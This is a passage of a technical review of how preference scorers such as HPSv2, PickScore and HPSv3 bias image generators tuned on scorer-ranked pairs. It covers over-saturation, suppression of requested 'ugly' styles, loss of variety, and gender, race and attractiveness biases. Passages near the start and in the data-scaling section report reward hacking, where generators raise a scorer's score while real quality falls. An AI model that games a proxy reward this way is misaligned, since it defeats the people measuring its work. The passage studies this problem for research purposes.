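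Reinforcement learning produces the same HPSv2 look in a more extreme form. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that image quality collapsed into severe over-saturation around step 160 of training with HPSv2, while the HPSv2 score kept rising. With UnifiedReward as the scorer, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the generator Janus-Pro developed striking backgrounds and over-saturated colours when trained with HPS. These experiments support the direction of HPSv2's bias, but they can't show how far a fixed set of pairs would push a generator, because the scorer rated new images throughout training.

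### Why the same scorer can help or harm

A scorer with a steady bias toward colour rewards more of it even in a garish picture, where it does harm, as well as in a dull one, where it helps. Suppose people like a colour intensity of 60 best, and tuning adds 10. A generator that starts at 45 moves to 55, closer to what people want, but one that starts at 65 moves to 75, further away.

Shen and colleagues attribute their results to how vibrant each generator's pictures were before tuning. BrushNet's were already vibrant, so training on pairs ranked by HPSv2, which favours vibrant pictures, pushed it towards harsh light and unnatural colours. FLUX.1 Fill's pictures were plainer, and the same bias improved them. PickScore's milder bias suited BrushNet better.

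This explanation fits the pictures, but two generators aren't enough to establish it. BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill also differ in architecture, training method and starting quality. A stronger test would be to make a dull version and a vivid version of one generator and tune both on HPSv2's pairs.

Before choosing a scorer, it helps to look at the untuned generator's pictures. Before training, it also helps to measure the average brightness and colour saturation of the preferred and rejected images with ordinary image software. If the preferred images are consistently more saturated, the builder can drop some of the pairs that show this difference until the two groups match. This would also remove some real preferences for colour, so it makes most sense for a generator whose images are already vivid.

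### More HPSv2 data, lower grades

Adding more preference pairs won't average out a consistent bias in them. For HPSv2, PickScore and the ensemble, Shen and colleagues increased the number of candidates per prompt and, separately, the amount of training data.

When generators were tuned on pairs ranked by HPSv2, their scores on HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and LAION Aesthetic rose with both kinds of increase, but GPT-4's grades fell markedly in the later stages. This is the pattern of reward hacking, and here it appeared with pairs ranked before training. Pairs ranked by PickScore were more robust but gave only moderate results, and pairs ranked by the ensemble gave the best results overall.

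The three scorers didn't use the same training settings in these runs, however. The team first searched for good settings for each one.

| Who chose the pairs | BrushNet, learning rate | BrushNet, β | FLUX.1 Fill, learning rate | FLUX.1 Fill, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.00001 | 4,000 | 0.000001 | 8,000 |
| PickScore | 0.0000001 | 2,000 | 0.0000001 | 2,000 |
| Ensemble | 0.000001 | 4,000 | 0.00001 | 2,000 |

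On BrushNet, the learning rate used with HPSv2 was 100 times the one used with PickScore. The team also measured the amount of data by training steps, so the runs with more data were also longer. Part of HPSv2's late drop could therefore come from overtraining. The learning rate can't explain everything, because on FLUX.1 Fill the ensemble had the highest rate and still did best.

The DPO loss may also be a cause, since it can fall while denoising gets worse for both images. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by scaling down the rejected image's gradient whenever it would worsen denoising of the preferred image. Running the HPSv2 experiment with this safeguard would help separate the effects of the scorer's bias from those of the loss's instability.

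GPT-4, used here as the judge, matched volunteers' choices on 86% of 500 inpainting pairs, while HPSv2 matched them on 82%, a difference of 20 pairs. When the two disagree about a tuned generator, GPT-4's judgment is therefore only modest evidence that HPSv2 is wrong. GPT-4 also supplied the brightness and colour ratings, so any bias in it would affect several steps of the argument. However, the visible over-saturation in the reinforcement learning studies makes the overall account more believable.

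### How far averaging ranks helps

Both generators, when trained on the ensemble's rankings, produce images that fall between those from HPSv2 and PickScore training in brightness, composition and colour. Their BrushBench results were also close to the best, so the ensemble is a sensible default when it isn't clear which scorer's bias would suit the generator.

The gains were larger with settings chosen for the ensemble. On BrushBench, the grade GPT-4 gave rose from 79.4 to 83.1 for BrushNet and from 83.9 to 87.6 for FLUX.1 Fill. Shen and colleagues break down these gains and show that they were mostly aesthetic.

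| Part of the grade | BrushNet before | After | FLUX.1 Fill before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics (of 40) | 30.3 | 33.5 | 32.6 | 35.1 |
| Structure (of 30) | 24.0 | 24.1 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Prompt match (of 30) | 25.1 | 25.5 | 26.3 | 26.9 |

For BrushNet, aesthetics account for nearly 90% of the improvement, so the generator learned much more about how a picture should look than about filling a hole convincingly. In a blind comparison, 30 volunteers also preferred the ensemble-tuned generators.

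Biases that the scorers share survive averaging, and the follow-up study tried several changes to improve the ensemble:

- Dropping VQAScore raised the grades to 83.7 for BrushNet and 89.0 for FLUX.1 Fill.
- Giving more weight to scorers whose pairs had earned high GPT-4 grades raised them to 83.5 and 89.2. This is partly circular, because GPT-4 then graded the result.
- Replacing the DPO loss with CaPO's finite target, using the share of comparisons each image won, gave 83.7 and 88.5.

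The gains for BrushNet are smaller than the ensemble's standard deviation of 0.9, so only the gains for FLUX.1 Fill are meaningful. Using win shares also strengthened the scorers' shared biases, and the team gave CLIPScore and Perception Encoder extra weight to offset this.

Averaging also won't fix scorers' weakness at detecting structural faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which only one image had a structural fault, such as a duplicated limb. HPS gave the image without the fault the higher score in 53% of pairs, and LAION Aesthetic did so in 42%. UnifiedReward reached 65% and ImageReward 68%, counting ties as half. ImageReward probably did best because its annotators had to mark distorted bodies.

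ArtifactReward is a vision-language model that estimates the chance that an image is free of artifacts, using a prompt refined on about 200 labelled images. It reached 80%. It was designed for reinforcement learning, but a builder could also use it to reject faulty candidates before forming pairs.

### Requests for unattractive pictures

Some users want a blurred, gloomy or ugly picture. If a scorer marks the prettier image as the winner anyway, the pair teaches the generator to ignore part of the prompt.

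Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested scorers on requests for features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to ask for two to four such features each. Generators made one image from the plain caption and one from the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model, which agreed well with human raters, judged which image fit the rewritten prompt better. The table shows how often scorers agreed with its choice when given the same prompt.

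| Scorer | Agreement (%) | Ranking measure (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, no preference training | 96.5 | 0.89 |
| CLIP, no preference training | 91.3 | 0.81 |
| PickScore | 85.1 | 0.71 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 | 0.71 |
| MPS | 70.6 | 0.58 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5 | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1 | 0.39 |

The ranking measure is fairer than the agreement rate, because a scorer could get a high agreement rate by always choosing the image made from the rewritten prompt, which was usually the right answer. Both columns put the scorers in nearly the same order. CLIP and BLIP, the backbones of several of these scorers, did better without preference training, so hard-to-understand prompts don't explain most of the scorers' errors. Training on general preferences seems to have lowered the scores they give to unattractive pictures, even when someone asked for one.

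PickScore again seems to favour polish less than the HPS family does, which fits the inpainting results. HPSv3 did worst, although it matches human preferences better than the older scorers do on ordinary images. Ma and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning with HPSv3 led to less reward hacking than with ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2. A scorer can avoid causing obvious over-saturation and still penalise unusual styles. Guo and colleagues partly blame how HPSv3's data was filtered. Its annotators had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists, and the team trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence in the preferred image, which removes much of the disagreement about taste.

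Negative emotions caused similar problems. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy people to look angry, fearful or sad, and tested whether each scorer picked the picture that matched the prompt's emotion. HPSv3 was right for 19% of the angry prompts, 32% of the fearful ones and 44% of the sad ones. HPSv2 was right for 70%, 64% and 88%, and untuned BLIP for 96%, 79% and 95%.

The bias extends to real photographs. Guo and colleagues selected 2,928 deliberately unconventional photographs, such as ones with blur or film grain, from a collection of rated photographs. For each, they generated a clean image from a description that left out the unusual style, then used HPSv3 to score both images against the full description. The clean image scored 5.9 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher when the photograph imitated damaged or low-quality film.

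They also scored about 10,000 paintings, which averaged 5.86, below the averages of most modern generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. These comparisons are across different prompts, which makes them unreliable even with one scorer. The photograph test is better evidence because both images had the same prompt.

Guo and colleagues also tested tuned generators, including two trained by reinforcement learning with preference scorers. They measured how far HPSv3's rating fell when a prompt asked for unattractive features. A small fall suggests that the generator kept making conventionally attractive pictures.

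| Generator | Tuned towards | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | – | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 1.1 |
| SD3.5-Medium | – | 5.2 |
| SD3.5-Medium | PickScore | 2.8 |
| SD3.5-Medium | GenEval, a test of prompt match | 4.9 |

In the GenEval row, which serves as a control, reinforcement learning towards prompt match barely changed the fall, so the preference scorers are the more likely cause in the other rows. DanceFlux's unattractive version fit the request no better than its ordinary version about 64% of the time. For the PickScore-tuned model, the rate at which the unattractive version fit better didn't fall significantly, so although its pictures became prettier, they didn't clearly fit requests less often.

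None of these generators learned from scorer-ranked pairs made in advance. The tests of scorers apply more directly to such pairs, because labelling a pair also means choosing the better of two images. But the two images in each test came from different prompts. Two candidates from the same prompt would differ less, so HPSv3 might not mislabel 62% of those pairs.

A polished default is reasonable when the prompt doesn't mention style, and most users probably want one. It is a problem only when the prompt asks for a different style, so a builder can find those prompts and label their preference pairs with VQAScore, CLIP or BLIP. The builder could also leave those prompts out of training so the generator keeps its original behaviour on them.

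### Loss of variety

Preference tuning can also make a generator's pictures more alike, because the formula behind DPO multiplies each image's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the image's reward. Suppose a generator draws photographs and paintings equally often for some prompt, and the reward is 1 higher for photographs. The ideal tuned model draws photographs 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and more than 99% at β = 0.2.

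Scorer labels can exaggerate a majority preference. If 60% of people prefer photographs, a scorer that has learned the majority view ranks the photograph higher whenever the two images are otherwise equally good. The preferences of the other 40% then have no influence on training.

The clearest evidence from pairs made in advance uses human labels. In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic and compared Diffusion-DPO with their own method, APO. Throughout training, images generated for the same prompt looked more alike with Diffusion-DPO than with APO, and the difference grew.

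The Fréchet inception distance from real images also rose during Diffusion-DPO training. With APO, it fell from about 20 to 16.65 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The distance depends on both variety and realism, so a rise could also mean that the pictures had become more stylised, and the direct comparison of images is better evidence about variety.

APO changes how the loss measures denoising error. Let δ be the difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. Diffusion-DPO uses ‖δ‖², which treats errors in every direction equally. APO uses

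‖δ‖² + λ‖Jᵀδ‖²

J describes how the reference model's prediction changes when its input changes slightly. The extra term gives more weight to errors in directions where the prediction changes sharply, which Wang and colleagues associate with leaving the range of realistic images. Setting λ to 0 gives Diffusion-DPO. Because APO changes the loss and not the labels, it should also work with scorer-ranked pairs, although the generator would still learn any bias in the pairs.

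With reinforcement learning, the loss of variety can be severe. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show PickScore-tuned generators repeating similar subjects and compositions across different random seeds. They explain that the penalty for straying from the reference model only acts on images the generator still makes, so once the generator stops making a certain kind of image, nothing in training brings it back. This problem is weaker with a fixed dataset, because the same images keep appearing in training, but a style that keeps losing comparisons will still become rarer.

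None of these experiments measured variety after training on scorer-ranked pairs, so the size of the effect there is unknown. A builder can measure it with little effort by generating ten images for each of a few hundred prompts before and after tuning, then comparing how much the images for each prompt differ. The prompts should leave the style open, because a prompt that asks for a photograph gives the generator little room to vary its style.

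## How a scorer's bias about people reaches the generator

The prompt "a photo of a doctor" leaves the doctor's gender, race, age and looks open. If a scorer rates one kind of person higher, its labels will favour that kind of person on many prompts, and training can push the generator towards them, as it can towards bright colours.

Three studies trace such biases from annotators to scorers and from scorers to generators. None of them involved training a generator on scorer-ranked pairs, so they provide only indirect evidence about it. Below, words such as "woman" and "White" describe how a person in a picture looks to a viewer or classifier, since generated people have no identity of their own.

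### What annotators prefer

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) searched two human-labelled datasets for pairs of images showing people doing any of 42 everyday activities, such as baking or fishing. They found 28,783 such pairs in HPDv2 and 14,958 in Pick-a-Pic. For pairs with a man in one image and a woman in the other, they counted how often people had chosen each. People chose the image of the man more often for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, and the image of the woman more often for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic.

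Coin flips would give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. So the evidence of a preference for men in HPDv2 is moderate, and the evidence of a preference for women in Pick-a-Pic is weak.

Cai and colleagues also report that White people make up 43% of the preferred images in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, and interpret this as a preference for White people. But annotators with no preference could produce the same figures if about 40% of the people shown to them were White.

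The evidence on attractiveness is clearer. For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that every face was AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, and all then rated how attractive each face was.

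The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, so that flaws in generated images couldn't explain the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were judging quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger when they judged aesthetics (p = 0.028), so careful wording of the instructions seems to reduce the bias without removing it. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking, so ranking a face highly may have raised its attractiveness rating.

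Mannering and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard from these choices, matching attractive generated faces against less attractive real ones. The generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The match-ups were hand-picked, but they show that attractiveness can outweigh realism.

### What scorers learn from those choices

To test scorers for gender bias, Cai and colleagues used the generator FLUX to make 100 images for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender. They scored each image against a prompt that left out the gender, standardized the scores, and subtracted the women's average from the men's.

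HPSv2.0, which was trained on HPDv2, favoured men by 0.60 standard deviations. HPSv2.1 favoured women by 0.10 and PickScore by 0.12, but neither differed reliably from untuned CLIP, which favoured women by 0.07. PickScore's bias was larger within some groups than on average. It favoured Latino women over Latino men by 0.35, and Indian men over Indian women by 0.15.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested scorers on three existing collections of matched images, which show nearly the same picture with people of different races and genders. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. They did so even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person, so the ranking didn't simply reflect a link between White people and good qualities. VQAScore did show that link, ranking images of White people highest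 for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

Scorers also tended to rate women higher for jobs that mostly women do in the United States, and men higher for jobs that mostly men do. The effect was strongest for plain portraits and weaker when the image included a uniform or a workplace, perhaps because those details were better evidence of the person's job.

The two studies had different results on race. On the FLUX images, HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest average score of the seven groups tested. The studies used different images and prompts, and possibly different versions of HPS, so a builder shouldn't assume that HPS favours White people in every setting.

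Mannering and colleagues took 100 face photographs and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, one at a time. They measured the correlation between each scorer's output and the strength of the edit. For the "attractive" attribute, the correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3, 0.49 for MPS and 0.30 for ImageReward. This was the strongest of the 40 correlations for all of these scorers except ImageReward. Untuned CLIP showed no such pattern, which suggests that it comes from preference training.

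Editing a face to look more attractive may change other things about it, so these correlations could overstate the bias. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's scores correlated at 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels in both datasets tested.

ImageReward's instructions to annotators stressed fidelity over beauty, which may explain its low correlation. But it was also one of the two scorers that most consistently ranked White people first, so a scorer can show little of one kind of bias and still show a lot of another.

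### What happens when a generator follows the score

Cai and colleagues tuned the same video generator with three scorers in turn, passing each scorer's gradient directly into the generator. Three vision-language models then classified the people in the videos. Their combined classifications correlated with human judgement at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

The table gives the published results converted to percentages. The prompts for the third column named an ethnicity but no gender, and those for the last column used only "a person".

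| Scorer used for tuning | Scorer's lean towards men | Men in the videos (%) | White people in the videos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90 | 89 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96 | 87 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61 | 93 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69 | 88 |

Tuning shifted the gender balance in the direction of each scorer's bias, but the size of the shift didn't match the strength of the bias. HPSv2.1's bias towards women was barely detectable, yet tuning with that scorer cut the share of men by 29 percentage points. Tuning with HPSv2.0, which had a much stronger bias towards men, raised their share by only 6 points, partly because the generator was already drawing men 90% of the time.

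A scorer's bias doesn't guarantee even the direction in which the generator shifts. T2V-Turbo-V1, a video model tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other scorers, shows men slightly more often than its base model does (92% against 88%).

Tuning with HPSv2.0 hardly changed the share of White people, although the excess reported by Cai and colleagues fell from 0.64 to 0.37. They measure how far each group lies from an equal share, and their published deviations add up only if an equal share means one divided by the number of groups that appeared. That number fell from four to two, which raised the equal share from a quarter to a half. After tuning with either version of HPS, everyone in the "a person" videos was White or Middle Eastern.

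Abdel Magid and colleagues left the generator's weights alone and optimised the random noise from which it starts. Their method, ReNO, repeats this update 100 times:

ε ← ε + η∇[K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, c), c)]

Here G(ε, c) is the image made from noise ε and prompt c, R is its score, K keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise, and η sets the step size. A positive λ raises the score and a negative one lowers it.

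The researchers first optimised full-body pictures of men and women doing ordinary things, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza, and used a classifier to count how many were sexualised. Optimising with PickScore raised the share of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones, averaged over three generators. It also increased exposed skin 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

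For race, they searched for starting noise that made the generator draw, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. They then optimised that noise for a higher score. After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, the classifier labelled over 80% of the images of Black subjects as White. Across all non-White subjects, the share whose label changed to White was 89.2% with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Images of White subjects nearly always kept their label.

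These generators produce little variety from such prompts, so almost any change to the carefully chosen noise might have brought back their usual output. But when the team optimised for a lower score instead, non-White subjects tended to stay non-White, so the scorers probably caused much of the change. The classifier remains a concern because it works by CLIP similarity and HPS is also built on CLIP.

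Mannering and colleagues used ReNO with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", and a separate network rated the attractiveness of the generated faces from 0 to 1. With the generator PixArt-α, the average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after 20 steps, and with SDXL-Turbo it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input, so its score should have fallen as the faces became more attractive, but it rose.

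In a smaller test with three prompts about faces, 61 of 300 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Most faces stayed in the same age group, but nearly all the others became younger. The shift towards women matches what HPSv2.1 did to the video generator.

The same team also changed generators' weights using a scorer's gradient, as Cai and colleagues had. They used HPSv2.1 to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, and PickScore to tune a model that generates only faces. Both generators' faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. With PickScore, non-White faces commonly became White. These results are stronger evidence of what training can do than those from noise optimisation, because changes to the weights persist beyond a single image.

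### Two attempts at correction

Cai and colleagues tried to steer the outcome by training new scorers on curated data. They built 2.94 million pairs from their FLUX images, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. They made two datasets from these pairs, labeling the man as preferred throughout one and the woman throughout the other. They then added 537,660 pairs from HPDv2 to each dataset and trained a CLIP-based scorer on each.

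The first scorer favoured men by 1.53 standard deviations, and the second favoured women by 0.74. Tuning the video generator with the first scorer raised the share of men from 90% to 98%, while tuning it with the second lowered the share to 65%. The second scorer's correction was uneven across ethnic groups, with men still making up 70% of Black subjects but only 55% of East Asian ones.

The woman-preferring scorer was about seven times as biased as HPSv2.1 but shifted the generator slightly less. Builders who try to offset a generator's bias this way therefore can't work out how much counter-bias they need from the scorer alone, and have to keep checking the generator's output. The team didn't train a neutral scorer because they expected it to preserve the generator's original imbalance. They also note that deciding what counts as fair representation requires consulting the people affected.

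An easier option when pairs are ranked in advance is to pair men only with men and women only with women whenever the prompt leaves gender open, so that no label ranks one gender above the other. This won't correct an existing imbalance, and it needs enough candidates of each gender. A generator that draws men 90% of the time will produce fewer than two women, the minimum for a pair, in a batch of 16 for about half the prompts.

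Mannering and colleagues leave the scorer as it is and correct its output. If S is the score and A is the face's predicted attractiveness, the adjusted score is

Ŝ = S + aA + b

They choose a and b to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score, which is zero when neither helps predict the other.

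The adjustment's parameters, a and b, were fitted on 1,000 images from each generator and tested on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 scoring images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the adjustment reduced the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four scorers and five generators, no correlation was above 0.11 after the adjustment.

The constant b doesn't affect how candidates rank, because it adds the same amount to every image's score. Suppose a is −2. One face scores 6.0 and has an attractiveness of 0.9, while another scores 5.5 and has an attractiveness of 0.5. Leaving out b, their adjusted scores are 4.2 and 4.5, so the second face now ranks higher.

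A lower correlation doesn't prove that the labels are better. Nobody checked the adjusted scores against human judgements of quality or trained a generator on them. Malformed faces probably also look unattractive, so the adjustment may wrongly raise some of their scores. It also makes no sense for prompts that ask for an attractive face.

### Would pairs ranked in advance have the same effect?

The generator experiments optimised the noise or passed the scorer's gradient to the generator. With DPO on ranked pairs, the bias should still reach the labels, because they come from the same scores. Suppose a scorer favours images of men by 0.60 of the standard deviation within each gender. In a random pair of one man and one woman, the man wins about 66% of the time. If the builder instead pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 images, eight of men and eight of women, the man wins in about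 90% of the pairs that contain a man and a woman.

The effect on the generator is harder to predict, because DPO learns only from the candidates in the dataset. If nearly every candidate for "a doctor" is a White man, few pairs differ in race or gender, so the scorer's bias affects few rankings. The original imbalance then remains, but training may not make it much worse. If the generator's output were more varied, the scorer's bias could affect more pairs.

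Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct test in *MJ-Bench*. They used DPO to tune six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one with feedback from HPSv2.1 and the others each with feedback from a different vision-language model. People then ranked the six generators' images for bias on 100 prompts. The HPSv2.1 version had an average rank of 2.21, second only to the GPT-4o version's 2.10, and the others ranged from 2.44 to 2.86.

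That is mildly encouraging for HPSv2.1, but the published comparison doesn't include the untuned generator, so all six versions could be more biased than the original. The comparison also doesn't report how often each group appeared.

An experiment that settled the question would need these parts:

1. Generate 16 candidates for each of several thousand prompts about people, most of which leave gender, race and age open.
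2. Choose one set of pairs at random and label it in four ways: with a single scorer, with an ensemble, with human choices, and at random.
3. Make a fifth dataset in which the same scorer ranks only pairs of people who look alike in gender, race and age.
4. Train the same generator on each dataset with identical DPO settings, at least three times.
5. Generate images for new prompts and have people, as well as a classifier not based on CLIP, record who appears in them.

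The random labels would serve as a control. Comparing the scorer's labels with the human labels would show whether the scorer adds to people's own bias, and the fifth dataset would show whether removing the contrasts between groups prevents the shift. With 2,000 independent images per generator, the standard error of a 50% share is 1.1 points, small enough to detect shifts much smaller than those in the video study.

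### Testing a scorer with matched images

Before using a scorer to label preference pairs, a developer can check it for bias by having it score two versions of a picture that differ only in how the person looks. The hard part is keeping everything else the same.

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened or darkened only the skin in each picture and tested four scorers on 54 generated faces and 210 real ones. Picking the candidate that LAION Aesthetic scored highest out of four shifted skin tone on the generated faces darker by 26 degrees on a dermatological scale, about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, but the shift on real faces was indistinguishable from zero. Selecting by HPSv2 favoured darker skin on generated faces and slightly lighter skin on real ones.

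Such a test partly measures how much scorers penalize any edit to an image. When Xu changed the lightness of everything except the skin, LAION Aesthetic and PickScore scores fell about as much as when the skin itself changed. Some attributes, such as body width, can't be tested this way, because stretching the torso distorted the picture and the distortion explained most of the change in score. Race can't be reduced to skin lightness, so these results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues.

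A practical test could go as follows:

1. Take a few hundred pictures of people, including both real photographs and images from the generator that will supply the candidates.
2. Edit one attribute in each picture, working in both directions. For gender, turn half the men into women and an equal number of women into men.
3. Make a control copy of each picture with an equally large edit to something irrelevant, such as the background.
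4. Score every version with a prompt that doesn't mention the attribute, and count how often each version wins.

Editing images in both directions, from man to woman and from woman to man, separates a scorer's bias about people from a tendency to score edited images lower. Suppose the scorer ranks the woman higher in 35% of the pairs that began with a man and in 75% of those that began with a woman. The average is 55%, which is a 5-point bias towards women, and the 20-point difference from that average in each group comes from the editing. With 200 pairs of each kind, the standard error of the average is about 2.3 points, so a 5-point bias is just detectable.

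Counting how often each group scores higher is a safer test of bias than checking whether two scores are close, because a scorer whose outputs all lie close together can easily pass the second test and still rank one group first every time. Chen and colleagues used the second test, counting a pair as unbiased if its scores differed by less than a threshold. By that measure, 31% of matched pairs were unbiased under PickScore, 41% under ImageReward and 55% under HPSv2.1.

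After testing the scorer on matched images, the builder should test it on real candidates, since those are what it will label. If the scorer prefers the woman in 60% of the pairs that show one woman and one man, people should label the same pairs. If they choose the woman 50% of the time, the scorer is adding a bias of its own. If they also choose her 60% of the time, the scorer is copying a human preference, and switching to human labels wouldn't remove the bias.

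### Why an ensemble can't cancel a shared bias

Averaging can partly offset opposite biases. HPSv2.0's bias of 0.60 towards men and PickScore's bias of 0.12 towards women average to 0.24 towards men. But all five preference scorers that Mannering and colleagues tested gave higher scores to more attractive faces. Syn-Pic's ensemble includes four of those scorers, so that bias would remain after averaging.

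Voting can strengthen a bias that scorers share. Suppose five scorers each pick the more attractive of two equally good faces 60% of the time, independently. A majority vote picks that face 68% of the time. If the builder keeps only the pairs on which all five agree, the more attractive face is preferred in 88% of them. A filter meant to remove unreliable labels would then leave a dataset much more biased than any of the scorers.
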